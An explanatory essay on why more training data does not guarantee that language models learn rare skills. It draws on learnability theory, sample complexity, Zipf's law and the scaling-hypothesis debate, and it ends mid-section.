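# Why more data does not guarantee full learning: sample complexity and the slow acquisition of rare capabilities

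## What can be learned eventually and what can be learned from the data there is

A large language model is a computer program that learns in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, by predicting what comes next at each point in an enormous body of text. It picks up abilities such as translation, arithmetic and programming because each of them helps to predict some of the text. For years developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Researchers disagree about how far this method can go. Some expect that a large enough model trained on enough text will learn everything the text records. Others hold that how quickly a model learns an ability depends on how often the text requires it, so the rarest abilities would take more text than exists. One practical reply is that developers can write or collect the rare material on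 purpose.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a learner would master an ability given unlimited data with how many examples it would need. Learning theorists have separate definitions and theorems for these two questions. A learner that would master an ability given unlimited data could need any number of examples to do so.

### Prediction loss and the scaling law

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model to make the token that really came next more probable. If the model gave that token probability q, the loss on that token is −log₂ q bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits. Prediction loss is the average of these losses over all the tokens of a text, so lower is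 better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early study of how loss changes with scale, reports this average in nats, which use the natural logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly random. If the next word in a text is the month of a stranger's birth, and all twelve months are equally likely, even a perfect predictor has a loss of log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, on that word. The irreducible loss is the average of these unavoidable losses.

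A scaling law is a fitted formula for the loss that a model will reach at a given size and with a given amount of data. The form that matters most here comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the irreducible loss (the paper writes it as E), which should equal the entropy, or true unpredictability, of natural text. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because the data is finite. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then choose the five constants L₀, A, B, α and β that best fit the observed losses. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same form to models that refine a whole passage in steps instead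 of writing it token by token, and reports exponents similar to those of ordinary models.

The data term shrinks slowly. If β were 0.3, halving it would take about ten times as much text, and cutting it to a tenth would take more than two thousand times as much. For rare abilities, it matters more that L is an average. If a skill helps prediction in a fraction p of the training data (its frequency), and a model without the skill needs b extra bits each time, the missing skill adds p × b to the loss. With b at 10 bits and p at one in a trillion, the addition is a hundred-billionth of a bit per token, far too small for an experimenter to detect. A loss very close to L₀ therefore doesn't show which rare skills a model has. Only a loss of exactly L₀ would guarantee that it has all of them, and the formula reaches L₀ only when N and D are both infinite.

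### Learnability in the limit

Mark Gold worked out the classic theory of learning from unlimited data in 1967. In his model, a language is a set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages that includes the true one. Strings from the true language arrive one at a time, in an order that an opponent may choose, and after each string the learner guesses which candidate is the true language. The learner identifies the language in the limit if every guess after some finite point is correct. Nobody tells the learner when it has passed that point, and the definition doesn't limit how late the point can come.

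Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give an example with two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. A learner can guess "even" until a string of odd length appears and "all" from then on. This rule is eventually right whichever language is the true one, so the language is learnable in the limit. But no fixed number of examples guarantees that the learner is right, because an opponent who chooses the order of the examples can hold back the odd-length strings for as long as he likes.

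Gold's best-known result was that even the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, are not identifiable in the limit from examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this kind of failure with sets of equally spaced whole numbers. Some sets have a starting point, while others extend for ever in both directions. The opponent lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "every number from 0 up". He then adds −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "every number from −1 up", adds −2, and so on. The true set is all the whole numbers, but the learner never settles on it.

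Later theorists obtained much more positive results by changing the task or the assumptions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan ask the learner only to produce new strings in the language, not to identify it. They prove that this is possible in the limit for every countable list of candidate languages, with no assumptions about probability and with the opponent still choosing the order of the examples. In *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2010) instead assume that the examples come from a probability distribution. They report that a learner can then recover the exact process that generates the sentences for a wide class of languages. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) describes an ideal learner that prefers the simplest explanation of its observations. Given an indefinitely long input, this learner can approximately predict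 the next word or sentence as far as anyone could, judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and produce language indistinguishable from what it has heard. This is about as strong a theoretical result as one could want for the idea that prediction teaches everything, but it depends on that indefinitely long input.

The generation result has a gap that matters for rare abilities. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out, the definition requires every output to be valid after some point, but it lets the generator leave out some strings of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may restrict its outputs to an increasingly sparse part of the language as it runs. A system could therefore meet the definition and never produce anything from whole regions of the language it was supposed to learn.

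In *Language Generation in the Limit* (which shares its main title with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's paper), Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) study how many examples the theorem needs when the list of candidates is finite. For any such list, some number of examples, fixed in advance, is always enough. That number can be huge, because several candidates may share a large but finite set of strings. Once the opponent has shown the learner all of these shared strings and no others, any new string the learner produces will be wrong for at least one of those candidates. The learner therefore needs more examples than the largest such overlap contains.

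For regular languages, the number of examples required can grow as 2^(n^F), where F is the number of candidates and n reflects the size of the machines that recognise them. With four candidates and n equal to 4, that is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ examples. For context-free languages, which are described by grammars with nested phrases, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number of examples, even with only two candidates. Arenas and colleagues prove this by turning an arbitrary computer program into a pair of grammars. If the program stops after t steps, the two languages share exactly 2^t strings, so a method for computing the sufficient number would also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general.

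These figures are worst cases, in which an opponent picks the least helpful examples. People do not write that way, so we can't use the figures to predict how much English a language model needs. They do show how little we can infer about how much data is needed from a proof that something is learnable in the limit.

### Sample complexity

Seventeen years after Gold, Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proposed a theory, now called probably approximately correct learning, in which learning must take a reasonable number of steps, meaning a number that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The examples come at random from a fixed source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a rule whose error rate on new examples from the same source is at most ε. The number of examples this takes is the sample complexity.

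For a finite set H of possible rules, one of which is exactly right, a short calculation gives a number. Take any rule whose error rate is above ε. The chance that it agrees with one random example is less than 1 − ε, and the chance that it agrees with m of them in a row is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). For this to be no larger than δ it is enough to have

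m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

and a learner that picks any rule consistent with that many examples will meet the guarantee. The formula is kinder than one might expect. Suppose that it takes 1,000 bits to write down a rule, so that there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules. For an error rate of 1% and a 99% chance of success, about 70,000 examples suffice. The number of rules enters only through its logarithm, while the demand for accuracy enters in full: an error rate of 0.1% takes ten times as many examples.

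The error rate ε is an average over the source of the examples, so a learner can meet the guarantee while lacking a rare skill entirely. A learner might handle everything correctly except one skill, at which it always fails. If a share p of the source's examples require that skill, the learner's error rate is p, which satisfies the guarantee whenever p is below ε. A user who needs only that skill would still see a failure rate of 100%.

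Ruling this out requires setting ε below p, and the number of examples then grows in proportion to 1/p. For a skill that comes up once in a trillion examples, the same set of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules gives a figure of about 7 × 10¹⁴. That many examples are enough, but a learner with well-chosen assumptions may need fewer. Unless it can work the skill out from other material, which researchers call transfer, it cannot start learning the skill until the first example appears, which takes 1/p examples on average.

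### The waiting time for a rare skill

An exposure is one occurrence of an instance of the skill during training. If a language model needs k exposures to learn the skill, and they occur with frequency p per token, it must train on about k/p tokens of text.

If a skill appears once in 10¹² tokens, a training set of 3 × 10¹³ tokens will contain about 30 examples of it. That training set is a hundred times the size of the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, which had 300 billion tokens. If a model needs 1,000 examples to learn the skill, it needs 10¹⁵ tokens. The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, since the measured number varies widely with the fact or skill, the model and the training method.

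There may not be 10¹⁵ tokens available. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites an estimate of about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens for all high-quality text by human writers. A model trained on all of it once would encounter the skill about 400 times, well short of the thousand needed. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that if trends continue, training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Estimates of this stock are rough, and a stock three times as large would be enough for this skill but far too small for one a hundred times rarer.

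The rarest items may never appear in the training data. If each of n tokens independently has probability p of containing an item, the chance that the item never appears is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). An item expected to appear three times has a 5% chance of never appearing, and an item expected to appear once has a 37% chance. Of a million different facts that each appear once per training set on average, about 368,000 would be missing. Clustering makes rare topics in real text even more likely to be missed. If an item's thirty expected mentions are concentrated in three expected documents, and documents rather than tokens are sampled at random, the chance of missing it rises from almost zero (e^(−30)) to 5% (e^(−3)).

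Missing rare items matters because together they make up a good deal of language. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a regularity known as Zipf's law after the linguist George Zipf, who made it famous in the 1930s and 1940s. The second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. If this held exactly for a vocabulary of a million words, the top 10,000 would account for 68% of all text and the other 990,000 for the remaining 32%, though none of those 990,000 would appear more than about once in 144,000 words. A group of items that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the data is called a long tail. Zipf's law is an observation about words, but some theories of scaling assume that it also holds for facts and skills in order to explain why loss falls so smoothly.

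### How long an ideal learner of English would wait

Linguists faced the same problem long before language models existed. Children hear possible sentences in their language, but people seldom tell them which sentences are impossible. Yet they end up knowing, for instance, that "want to" can shrink to "wanna" in "Which team do you wanna beat?" but not in "Which team do you wanna win?" Many linguists concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. The limit theorem of Hsu, Chater and Vitányi is partly a reply to them. Hsu and Chater (2010) had already estimated, in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, how much English an ideal learner would need to learn 19 such restrictions.

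Their learner scores each grammar by adding the bits needed to write it down to the bits needed to encode everything the learner has heard, using the grammar's probabilities, and prefers the grammar with the smallest total. The number of bits needed for encoding is −log₂ of a probability, the same measure as prediction loss. An extra rule adds a fixed number of bits to the grammar and saves a few bits of encoding each time it applies, so the learner adopts it once the total savings exceed the bits added. The number of exposures needed is the number of bits added divided by the bits saved per exposure.

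The verb "donate" shows how this works. English speakers say "I gave the museum some money", but not "I donated the museum some money". A learner that puts "donate" in the same class as "give" expects the ungrammatical form about 80% of the time, and needs 2.3 bits to encode the grammatical form each time it occurs. Hsu and Chater estimate that a separate rule for "donate" takes 45 or 90 bits to encode, depending on how large a grammar the learner already has. The rule also lets the learner describe "give" more accurately, which brings the total saving to between 2.6 and 4.9 bits per occurrence of "donate". The savings therefore make up for the length of the rule after 9 to 34 occurrences. To convert occurrences into time, Hsu and Chater counted each construction in up to five collections of English and assumed that a child hears six million words a year.

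| Restriction | Relevant occurrences per year | Occurrences needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "she's" for "she is" at the end of a sentence | 1,350 to 6,700 | 30 to 237 | at most 0.2 |
| No "donated the museum some money" | 7 to 16 | 9 to 34 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| No "gonna" before a place ("I'm gonna the store") | 37 to 438 | 108 to 3,300 | 0.3 to 59 |
| No "that" in "Who do you think that called mom?" | 10 to 86 | 980 to 7,900 | 11 to 757 |
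| No "wanna" in "Which team do you wanna win?" | 0.2 to 1.2 | 386 to 10,200 | 322 to 38,400 |

The ranges cover the different collections and both assumptions about the size of the learner's grammar. The "wanna" rule brought no saving in one collection, so the learner would never adopt it there.

All five restrictions are learnable in the limit so long as the rule saves anything, but learning them takes from about two days to tens of thousands of years. Frequency explains much of the spread. A child would hear the kind of question in which "wanna" is impossible about once a year or less. But k matters as well as p. "Donate" is about as rare as the "that" construction is by some estimates, yet the learner masters it far sooner because each occurrence is much more informative. Speakers drop "that" about 95% of the time even where they are free to keep it, so one more omission is only weak evidence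 of a rule.

Hsu and Chater present these figures to demonstrate a method, and the long waits need careful interpretation. Most young adults know the restrictions on "wanna" and "that", so people learn them much faster than the ideal learner does. Intonation, gesture, schooling or inborn biases may help them. Or the restriction may be one case of a broader rule that comes up much more often, in which case the ideal learner's description of the rule was too narrow and the true wait is shorter. Experiments with children give some support to the relative order of the estimates. In an earlier study of eight verbs, the longer the estimated wait for a verb's restriction, the more readily eight-year-olds accepted a sentence that broke it, except in the case of "pour". The estimated wait matched their judgements better than the verb's frequency did.

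At six million words a year, 38,400 years comes to about 230 billion words, which is roughly the amount of text in GPT-3's training set and less than a hundredth of 3 × 10¹³ tokens. A language model trained on this much text could therefore learn a restriction that is far out of a child's reach, provided that it uses its examples as well as the ideal learner does. Sample efficiency describes how few examples a learner needs, and Hsu and Chater's calculation does not guarantee that a real model comes near the ideal. The amount of text needed grows in proportion to a construction's rarity, so a construction a thousand times rarer than this one would again be out of reach.

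The estimates for "gonna" suggest that the choice of text also affects how long learning takes. In recordings of adults talking to small children, the relevant construction occurs 438 times a year. In a large mixed collection of American speech and writing, it occurs 37 times a year, and "gonna" is a much less common choice there, so each occurrence is less informative. The ideal learner needs about four to seven months with the speech to children and 32 to 58 years with the mixed collection. The learner and the rule are the same in both cases, so the choice of text alone changes the learning time by a factor of about a hundred. The exact ratio is uncertain because the rate for speech to children is based on only about 25 occurrences in a sample of 342,000 words.

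People don't talk to toddlers to teach them where "gonna" is impossible. Both collections are incidental data, because people made the material for other reasons and the construction occurs in it by chance. Targeted data is material that someone chooses or makes to teach a particular skill, and it changes p directly. For the skill that appears once in 10¹² tokens, it would take 10¹⁵ tokens of incidental text to get a thousand examples. A thousand worked examples of 500 tokens each take half a million tokens, which is two billion times fewer. However, someone has to know which skill is missing and be able to produce correct examples of it. For skills that nobody has thought to list, the model has only the incidental text.

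## The case that predicting more text teaches everything in the end

Some researchers think incidental text is enough if a large enough model trains on enough of it. The best-known statement of this view is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which the independent writer Gwern Branwen published after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once engineers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger versions of it, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak form, which Branwen attributes to the AI company DeepMind, size matters but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

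### Why a lower loss would require reasoning

People's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, history, and what the writers know about each other. A model can predict some of this writing from shallow patterns, which it learns first because they are simple and common. Its remaining errors are then where those patterns fail, so it can only reduce its loss further by learning something deeper. Branwen illustrates this order with rough loss figures from his experience with small networks that predict one character at a time. Losses per character are much lower than losses per token.

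| Loss in bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: all 256 possible bytes are equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| Below 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and imitation of genres; a few sentences at a time sound human |
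| About 0.7 | What Branwen takes to be human performance |

The later improvements are tiny when measured in bits. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability loses one bit at the pronoun. The sentence has 73 characters, so predicting the pronoun correctly lowers the loss by only about 0.014 bits per character, even though any reader would notice the wrong one. Branwen estimates that the errors that remain when samples sound human, such as a person who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss.

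Branwen concludes that the last reductions in prediction error require the deepest understanding. He estimates that models trail people by more than 0.4 bits per character, and argues that this gap reflects everything the models still get wrong, from whether ice cream melts in a freezer to the schemes of a dozen rivals at a dinner party. The size of the gap is uncertain, however. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess the next letters of a text and estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At the upper end of that range, there would be no gap. Any forecast of when models will match people depends on the exact human figure, though the argument about what they still have to learn does not.

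Leo Gao, another early proponent, makes a similar case in *Building AGI Using Language Models* (2020). He argues that training gives far more weight to grammar and spelling than to logical consistency, but that once a model's grammar is nearly perfect, it can only improve by modelling the world. He also gives a way to convert quality into bits. If a person has to read N samples of L tokens each to find one good one, a model that wrote only good samples would give each of them about N times the probability. That would lower its loss on them by log₂ N bits per sample, or (log₂ N)/L bits per token. Branwen reported reading a few hundred poems from the smallest version of GPT-2 to find a good one, and about five from GPT-3. If "a few hundred" means 300 and a poem has 200 tokens, that improvement corresponds to about 0.03 bits per token. A change in loss that looks negligible on a graph can therefore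 make a large difference to a reader.

A model could also reduce its loss by memorising, so proponents need to explain why it would learn general methods instead. Branwen argues that memorising eventually takes too much space. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space needed for a general method of addition, so at first it stores sums. But there are about eight billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers, and a large body of text contains more sums than the network can store. At some point the general method becomes the more compact way to predict them all, and training favours it.

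This explanation works best for problems that come up often and in many variations, as Branwen acknowledges when he compares models to people. He writes that people practise everyday actions enough to learn a separate routine for each, but may see too few instances of a rare problem to do better than memorise the answers. General methods are useful between these extremes, for problems that are similar but not identical. On this account, a model would learn to handle a rare problem only if the problem resembled enough common ones, so the argument relies on transfer for the abilities in dispute.

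### What a perfect predictor would know

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2023) that to predict the next token well enough, a model has to understand the reality that led someone to write it, including people's thoughts and feelings. Patel asked whether a model trained to imitate people could surpass them. Sutskever thought it could, because a good enough predictor could work out what a person of exceptional insight would do even if no such person had ever lived.

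*The Limit of Language Models*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this further. It argues that a model trained to minimise its loss on everything people have written will, in the limit, converge on strongly superhuman general intelligence. Much of what people write records the world directly, as in experimental results, database files and server logs. To predict the readings in a laboratory record, a model would have to know something about the process the laboratory was measuring. The essay therefore treats the sum of recorded human knowledge as the least a model could learn in the limit, since the model might also draw new conclusions from that record.

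The essay gives several caveats. People have never written down much of what they know how to do. If the text fits several possible worlds equally well, even perfect prediction would not reveal which one is ours. The choice of training data and the design of the network also limit what a real model learns, so it may never reach the theoretical bound.

### Branwen's doubts and GPT-3

Branwen was not always persuaded. He calls the argument "logically impeccable" but writes that it had always felt to him like a magic trick. Computer scientists already had several algorithms that could solve any problem in theory, given computers bigger than the universe, and prediction might have been another. Subtle abilities such as logical reasoning might leave such a faint trace in the data that learning them would take more text than exists. A model might also keep absorbing facts throughout training without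 ever learning to reason.

GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind. He had expected the returns from greater size to be shrinking noticeably by 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, 117 times as many as GPT-2, yet its loss fell about as earlier scaling laws predicted. Given a few examples in its input, it could also do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Branwen decided that the method had needed only more computing power and data than anyone had been willing to pay for.

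Branwen supports this with a comparison that appears to contain an error. He gives GPT-2's loss as about 3.3 and GPT-3's as about 1.73, and says that GPT-3 halved the loss. But he calculates the first figure in bits, using a base-2 logarithm, and takes the second from a type of scaling formula that gives nats. In bits, GPT-3's loss is about 2.5, so the loss fell by about a quarter. The correction helps his case, because it means that a smaller improvement in loss brought all the new abilities. His formula also predicts that a thousand times more computing power would reduce the loss by a further 28%, slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He says he doesn't know what a model would learn from that further improvement, and doesn't know of anyone who does.

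GPT-3 disproved the fear that no useful ability would emerge from a practical amount of text. But the abilities it showed were ones that web pages exercise often, such as arithmetic, translation and solving word puzzles. Its success is much weaker evidence about abilities that appear a few times in a trillion tokens. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen reports that the scaling curves still had not bent, but concedes that a model will memorise an enormous number of facts before it learns to reason, because facts reduce the loss a lot and reasoning helps to predict the next token only "once in a great while, subtly".

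### The steps that a sceptic accepts

The clearest outline of the argument comes from a critic. In *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (2021), nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who ran a language-model bot on the blogging site Tumblr, reconstructs the reasoning of Branwen, Gao and others. He published it as an unfinished draft and noted that he no longer fully endorsed all of it. The argument begins with three claims:

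1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data. No new ideas are necessary, so somebody will do it.
2. Loss could continue to fall all the way to the irreducible loss, at which point the model has found every pattern in the text, however hard.
3. A model that had found every pattern would have a large fraction of all human abilities.

To support the last claim, nostalgebraist lists things a perfect predictor would have to be able to do. It would have to write a textbook on étale cohomology, an advanced branch of mathematics, and translate between any two languages that any linguist can. It would also have to play every part in a debate between leading economists, inventing each one's arguments on the spot. A model that cannot do one of these things will predict some texts worse than a perfect predictor would, so its loss will be above the minimum.

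He accepts all three claims and disagrees with the enthusiasts only about a fourth, which is that abilities improve fast enough as loss falls for the process to matter in practice.

The three claims have different kinds of support. The evidence that loss keeps falling is experimental and covers only the sizes researchers have tried. The claim about reaching the irreducible loss is the weakest. As nostalgebraist says, the remaining patterns might at some point be too hard for the models, and there was little evidence either way. Scaling laws can't settle this, because the constant L₀ in the formula is the level towards which the fitted curve flattens. If no model in the experiments could learn a certain kind of pattern, the fitted L₀ would include the loss from that pattern as if it were irreducible. The claim about human abilities almost follows from the definition of a perfect predictor,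 but it holds only once prediction is perfect. People write about étale cohomology so seldom that a model could get extremely close to the minimum loss without learning any of it.

### Small gains per step and large gains on long tasks

One reply to nostalgebraist is that a small improvement in loss can matter a great deal to a user. In the comments on his post, janus, a pseudonymous researcher who had experimented extensively with GPT-3, pointed out that many useful tasks take many steps, and that one serious mistake can ruin the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 90% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 0.003% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds about 37% of the time. A gain of nine percentage points per step would make a task that had seemed impossible to a user seem feasible.

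*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a model has probability s of completing a task of ln s / ln p steps. The last column of the table uses s = 50%.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 100 steps | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |

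Each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the model can handle tasks about ten times as long. The length of feasible tasks can therefore grow quickly even as loss improves ever more slowly.

Nostalgebraist replied that he hadn't thought of this argument before, and asked why it doesn't apply to ordinary writing. Writing a page also takes hundreds of steps, yet the quality of models' prose improves smoothly with size. He suggested that an odd word choice rarely ruins a text, and that even small models get nearly every token of ordinary text right enough. He concluded that the argument matters only while a model's accuracy per step is crossing the range in which pⁿ changes quickly. Every many-step task has such a range, but a model may be far below it or already past it.

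According to the formula, for success on a 100-step task to rise from 10% to 90%, accuracy per step has to rise from 97.7% to 99.9%, so the error rate must fall by a factor of about 22. This factor is almost the same for any long task. How sudden the change looks depends on how quickly the error rate falls with scale. If ten times the computing power cuts the error rate to a tenth, the whole transition takes 22 times the computing power, and one new generation of models might cover it. If it only halves the error rate, the transition takes nearly 30,000 times the computing power and would look gradual.

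The calculation also assumes that every step is equally hard. If 99 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time but one requires a rare skill the model manages only 10% of the time, the task succeeds about 9% of the time. Making the other 99 steps perfect would raise that only to 10%. Compounding makes a model's existing skills far more useful, but it can't make up for a skill the model hasn't learned.

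Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that takes many steps but no rare knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They tested models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters from two families, without letting them write out any reasoning. All except the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, and the larger ones stayed accurate for considerably longer. This supports janus's point, since size improved reliability on a task the models already knew how to do. But within 15 turns, even the best model was getting fewer than half of its totals right.

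Accuracy also fell as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes they included, the worse the model did at turn 100, and larger models were just as prone to this. The effect disappeared in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-V3 could not carry out even four steps within a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Developers had trained these reasoning models with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, so their results are not evidence that prediction alone teaches this ability.

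### Whether abilities really arrive suddenly

If abilities arrive suddenly, a smooth fall in loss could bring surprising new ones, as proponents of scaling expect. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, an exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so scores can jump while the model's probability for each correct token rises smoothly. This is the effect janus described, with the tokens of the answer as the steps.

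The scoring method does not explain every sudden improvement. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks on which scores jumped even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and writing words in the phonetic alphabet. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions, one in Chinese. The researchers scored models by the share of correct answers and by two smooth measures of the probability the models gave each option. All three began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

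That result gives proponents some support for treating loss as a guide to ability. It also means that a model's scores can stay flat for a long time while its loss falls, and that the scores are little help in predicting how far away the improvement is. The researchers found the threshold by training models past it, which nobody can do for an ability that no model yet has.

### How far away the end point is

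The argument gives a plausible reason why a model would move from easy patterns to harder ones and have learned them all by the time it reaches the irreducible loss. It doesn't establish how much text any particular ability takes. Gao thought models would "most likely" get close to the entropy of text, but said nobody knows how close they would have to get for their knowledge of the world to be good enough.

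A model may never reach the point where "the easy patterns are used up", because the long tail contains a vast number of plain facts, such as the names of minor officials and the populations of small towns. Each is easy to store, and many appear more often than a given rare skill. A model could keep reducing its loss on such facts throughout training, just as the scaling law predicts, and run out of text before it had seen enough examples of the rare skill to learn it.

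Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that the data would run out one day, and that developers would need other ways to improve their models by then. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he later described the models' ability to generalise as "inadequate". A model that generalises poorly needs more examples of each skill, so the amount of text matters more.

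## The case that frequency sets the pace

The fourth claim in nostalgebraist's outline, that scaling makes models smarter "fast enough to matter", doesn't follow from the other three. Even if loss keeps falling, and even if a perfect predictor would have most human abilities, a noticeable gain in intelligence could take ten times as much computing power or 10¹⁰⁰ times as much. Scaling laws would help us forecast the next few years only in the first case. He also describes a variant in which most of the abilities people care about affect only the last small amount of loss above the irreducible loss.

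Enthusiasts reply that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2, but in 2021 nostalgebraist thought this evidence was weaker than it looked. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 by including a few solved examples in its input, and on most tasks it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. He wrote that no one knew whether the extra size had added little or the tests had drawn out only a small part of what GPT-3 could do. He later corrected this, because other researchers had found a fairer way to test models of GPT's type, but he knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3. Janus, who took the enthusiasts' side, agreed that the fourth claim was a crux of the dispute.

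In the same exchange, nostalgebraist suggested that ordinary writing is easy for these models, even though it can involve any task, because they have practiced each task roughly in proportion to how often writing requires it. Writing requires a task about as often as the task occurs in natural text, which is what the models train on. Several researchers have built mathematical models of scaling on this link between frequency and ability.

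### How little a rare skill changes the loss

The loss is an average over tokens, so a skill that saves 2 bits on one token in a billion lowers it by only 2 × 10⁻⁹ bits per token, and training pushes a model towards that skill very weakly. Developers update a model using one batch of text at a time. If each batch has four million tokens, only about one batch in 250 contains a token where the skill helps, and even in that batch the skill affects only one token in four million.

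The loss curve hardly shows the skill either. Researchers measure loss on a sample of held-out text, so the measurement has a sampling error. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 bits, the error in an average over n tokens is about 3/√n bits. Reducing this error to 2 × 10⁻⁹ bits would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, more than 5,000 times the estimated stock of high-quality human text. Comparing two models on the same text removes much of the noise, but two real models also differ on many other tokens.

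The loss favours rare skills in one respect. It rises as a model's probability for the right token falls, so training rewards correcting very bad predictions more than refining good ones. Nostalgebraist argues that models therefore improve their weakest areas first and "abhor a skill vacuum". But this effect is limited compared with differences in frequency, which reach factors of millions or billions. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 100,000 tokens has a loss of only about 17 bits, so a skill that corrects predictions this bad is worth perhaps eight times as much per use as one that saves 2 bits.

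A model may still learn a skill that makes up a tiny share of the loss. A skill that comes up once in a billion tokens will come up about 30,000 times in a training set of 3 × 10¹³ tokens, and that may be plenty. To say when a model will learn such a skill, we need an account of how exposures build up.

### From frequencies to a smooth scaling curve

The standard account treats a body of text as a long list of separate skills and facts. The derivation has four steps:

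1. Rank the skills from the most to the least common, and suppose that skill k helps with a share p_k = c/k^(1+α) of the examples. Here α is a positive number, and c makes the shares add up to 1. This is a slightly steeper form of Zipf's law.
2. After D examples, the learner has met skill k about D × p_k times. Suppose that it learns any skill after meeting it τ times. It has then learned every skill up to rank K = (cD/τ)^(1/(1+α)).
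3. The skills beyond rank K are still missing. Adding up their shares gives about (c/α) × K^(−α).
4. If a missing skill costs b bits whenever an example calls for it, the loss above the irreducible level is b times that sum. Since K grows as D^(1/(1+α)), this remaining loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

With α = 1, the number of skills learned grows as the square root of the data. Learning a skill ten times further down the ranking therefore takes 100 times as much data. The table assumes that each skill takes 100 exposures to learn.

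| Training examples | Skills learned | Share of examples that need a missing skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 78 | 0.78% |
| 10⁸ | 780 | 0.078% |
| 10¹⁰ | 7,800 | 0.0078% |
| 10¹² | 78,000 | 0.00078% |

The learner acquires each skill at a definite moment, but the average loss falls smoothly throughout. By the last row, only one example in 128,000 requires a skill that the learner lacks, yet the learner would need about 160 trillion examples to reach skill number one million.

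The value of α strongly affects both the loss and the number of skills, but in opposite ways. The middle row of the next table corresponds to β = 0.3 in the scaling law, the value used earlier for illustration. The last row uses an estimate from real language models.

| α | Extra data to reach skills ten times further down | Fall in remaining loss from doing so | Extra data to halve the remaining loss |
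|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 90% | 4 times |
| 0.43 | 27 times | 63% | 10 times |
| 0.083 | 12 times | 17% | about 8,500 times |

When α is small, frequency declines slowly with rank, so the next skills are not much rarer than the ones before them. But there are so many skills that learning ten times as many barely lowers the loss. A model can therefore still be learning new skills quickly when its loss curve is nearly flat. In every row, the amount of data needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency.

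### Versions of the model

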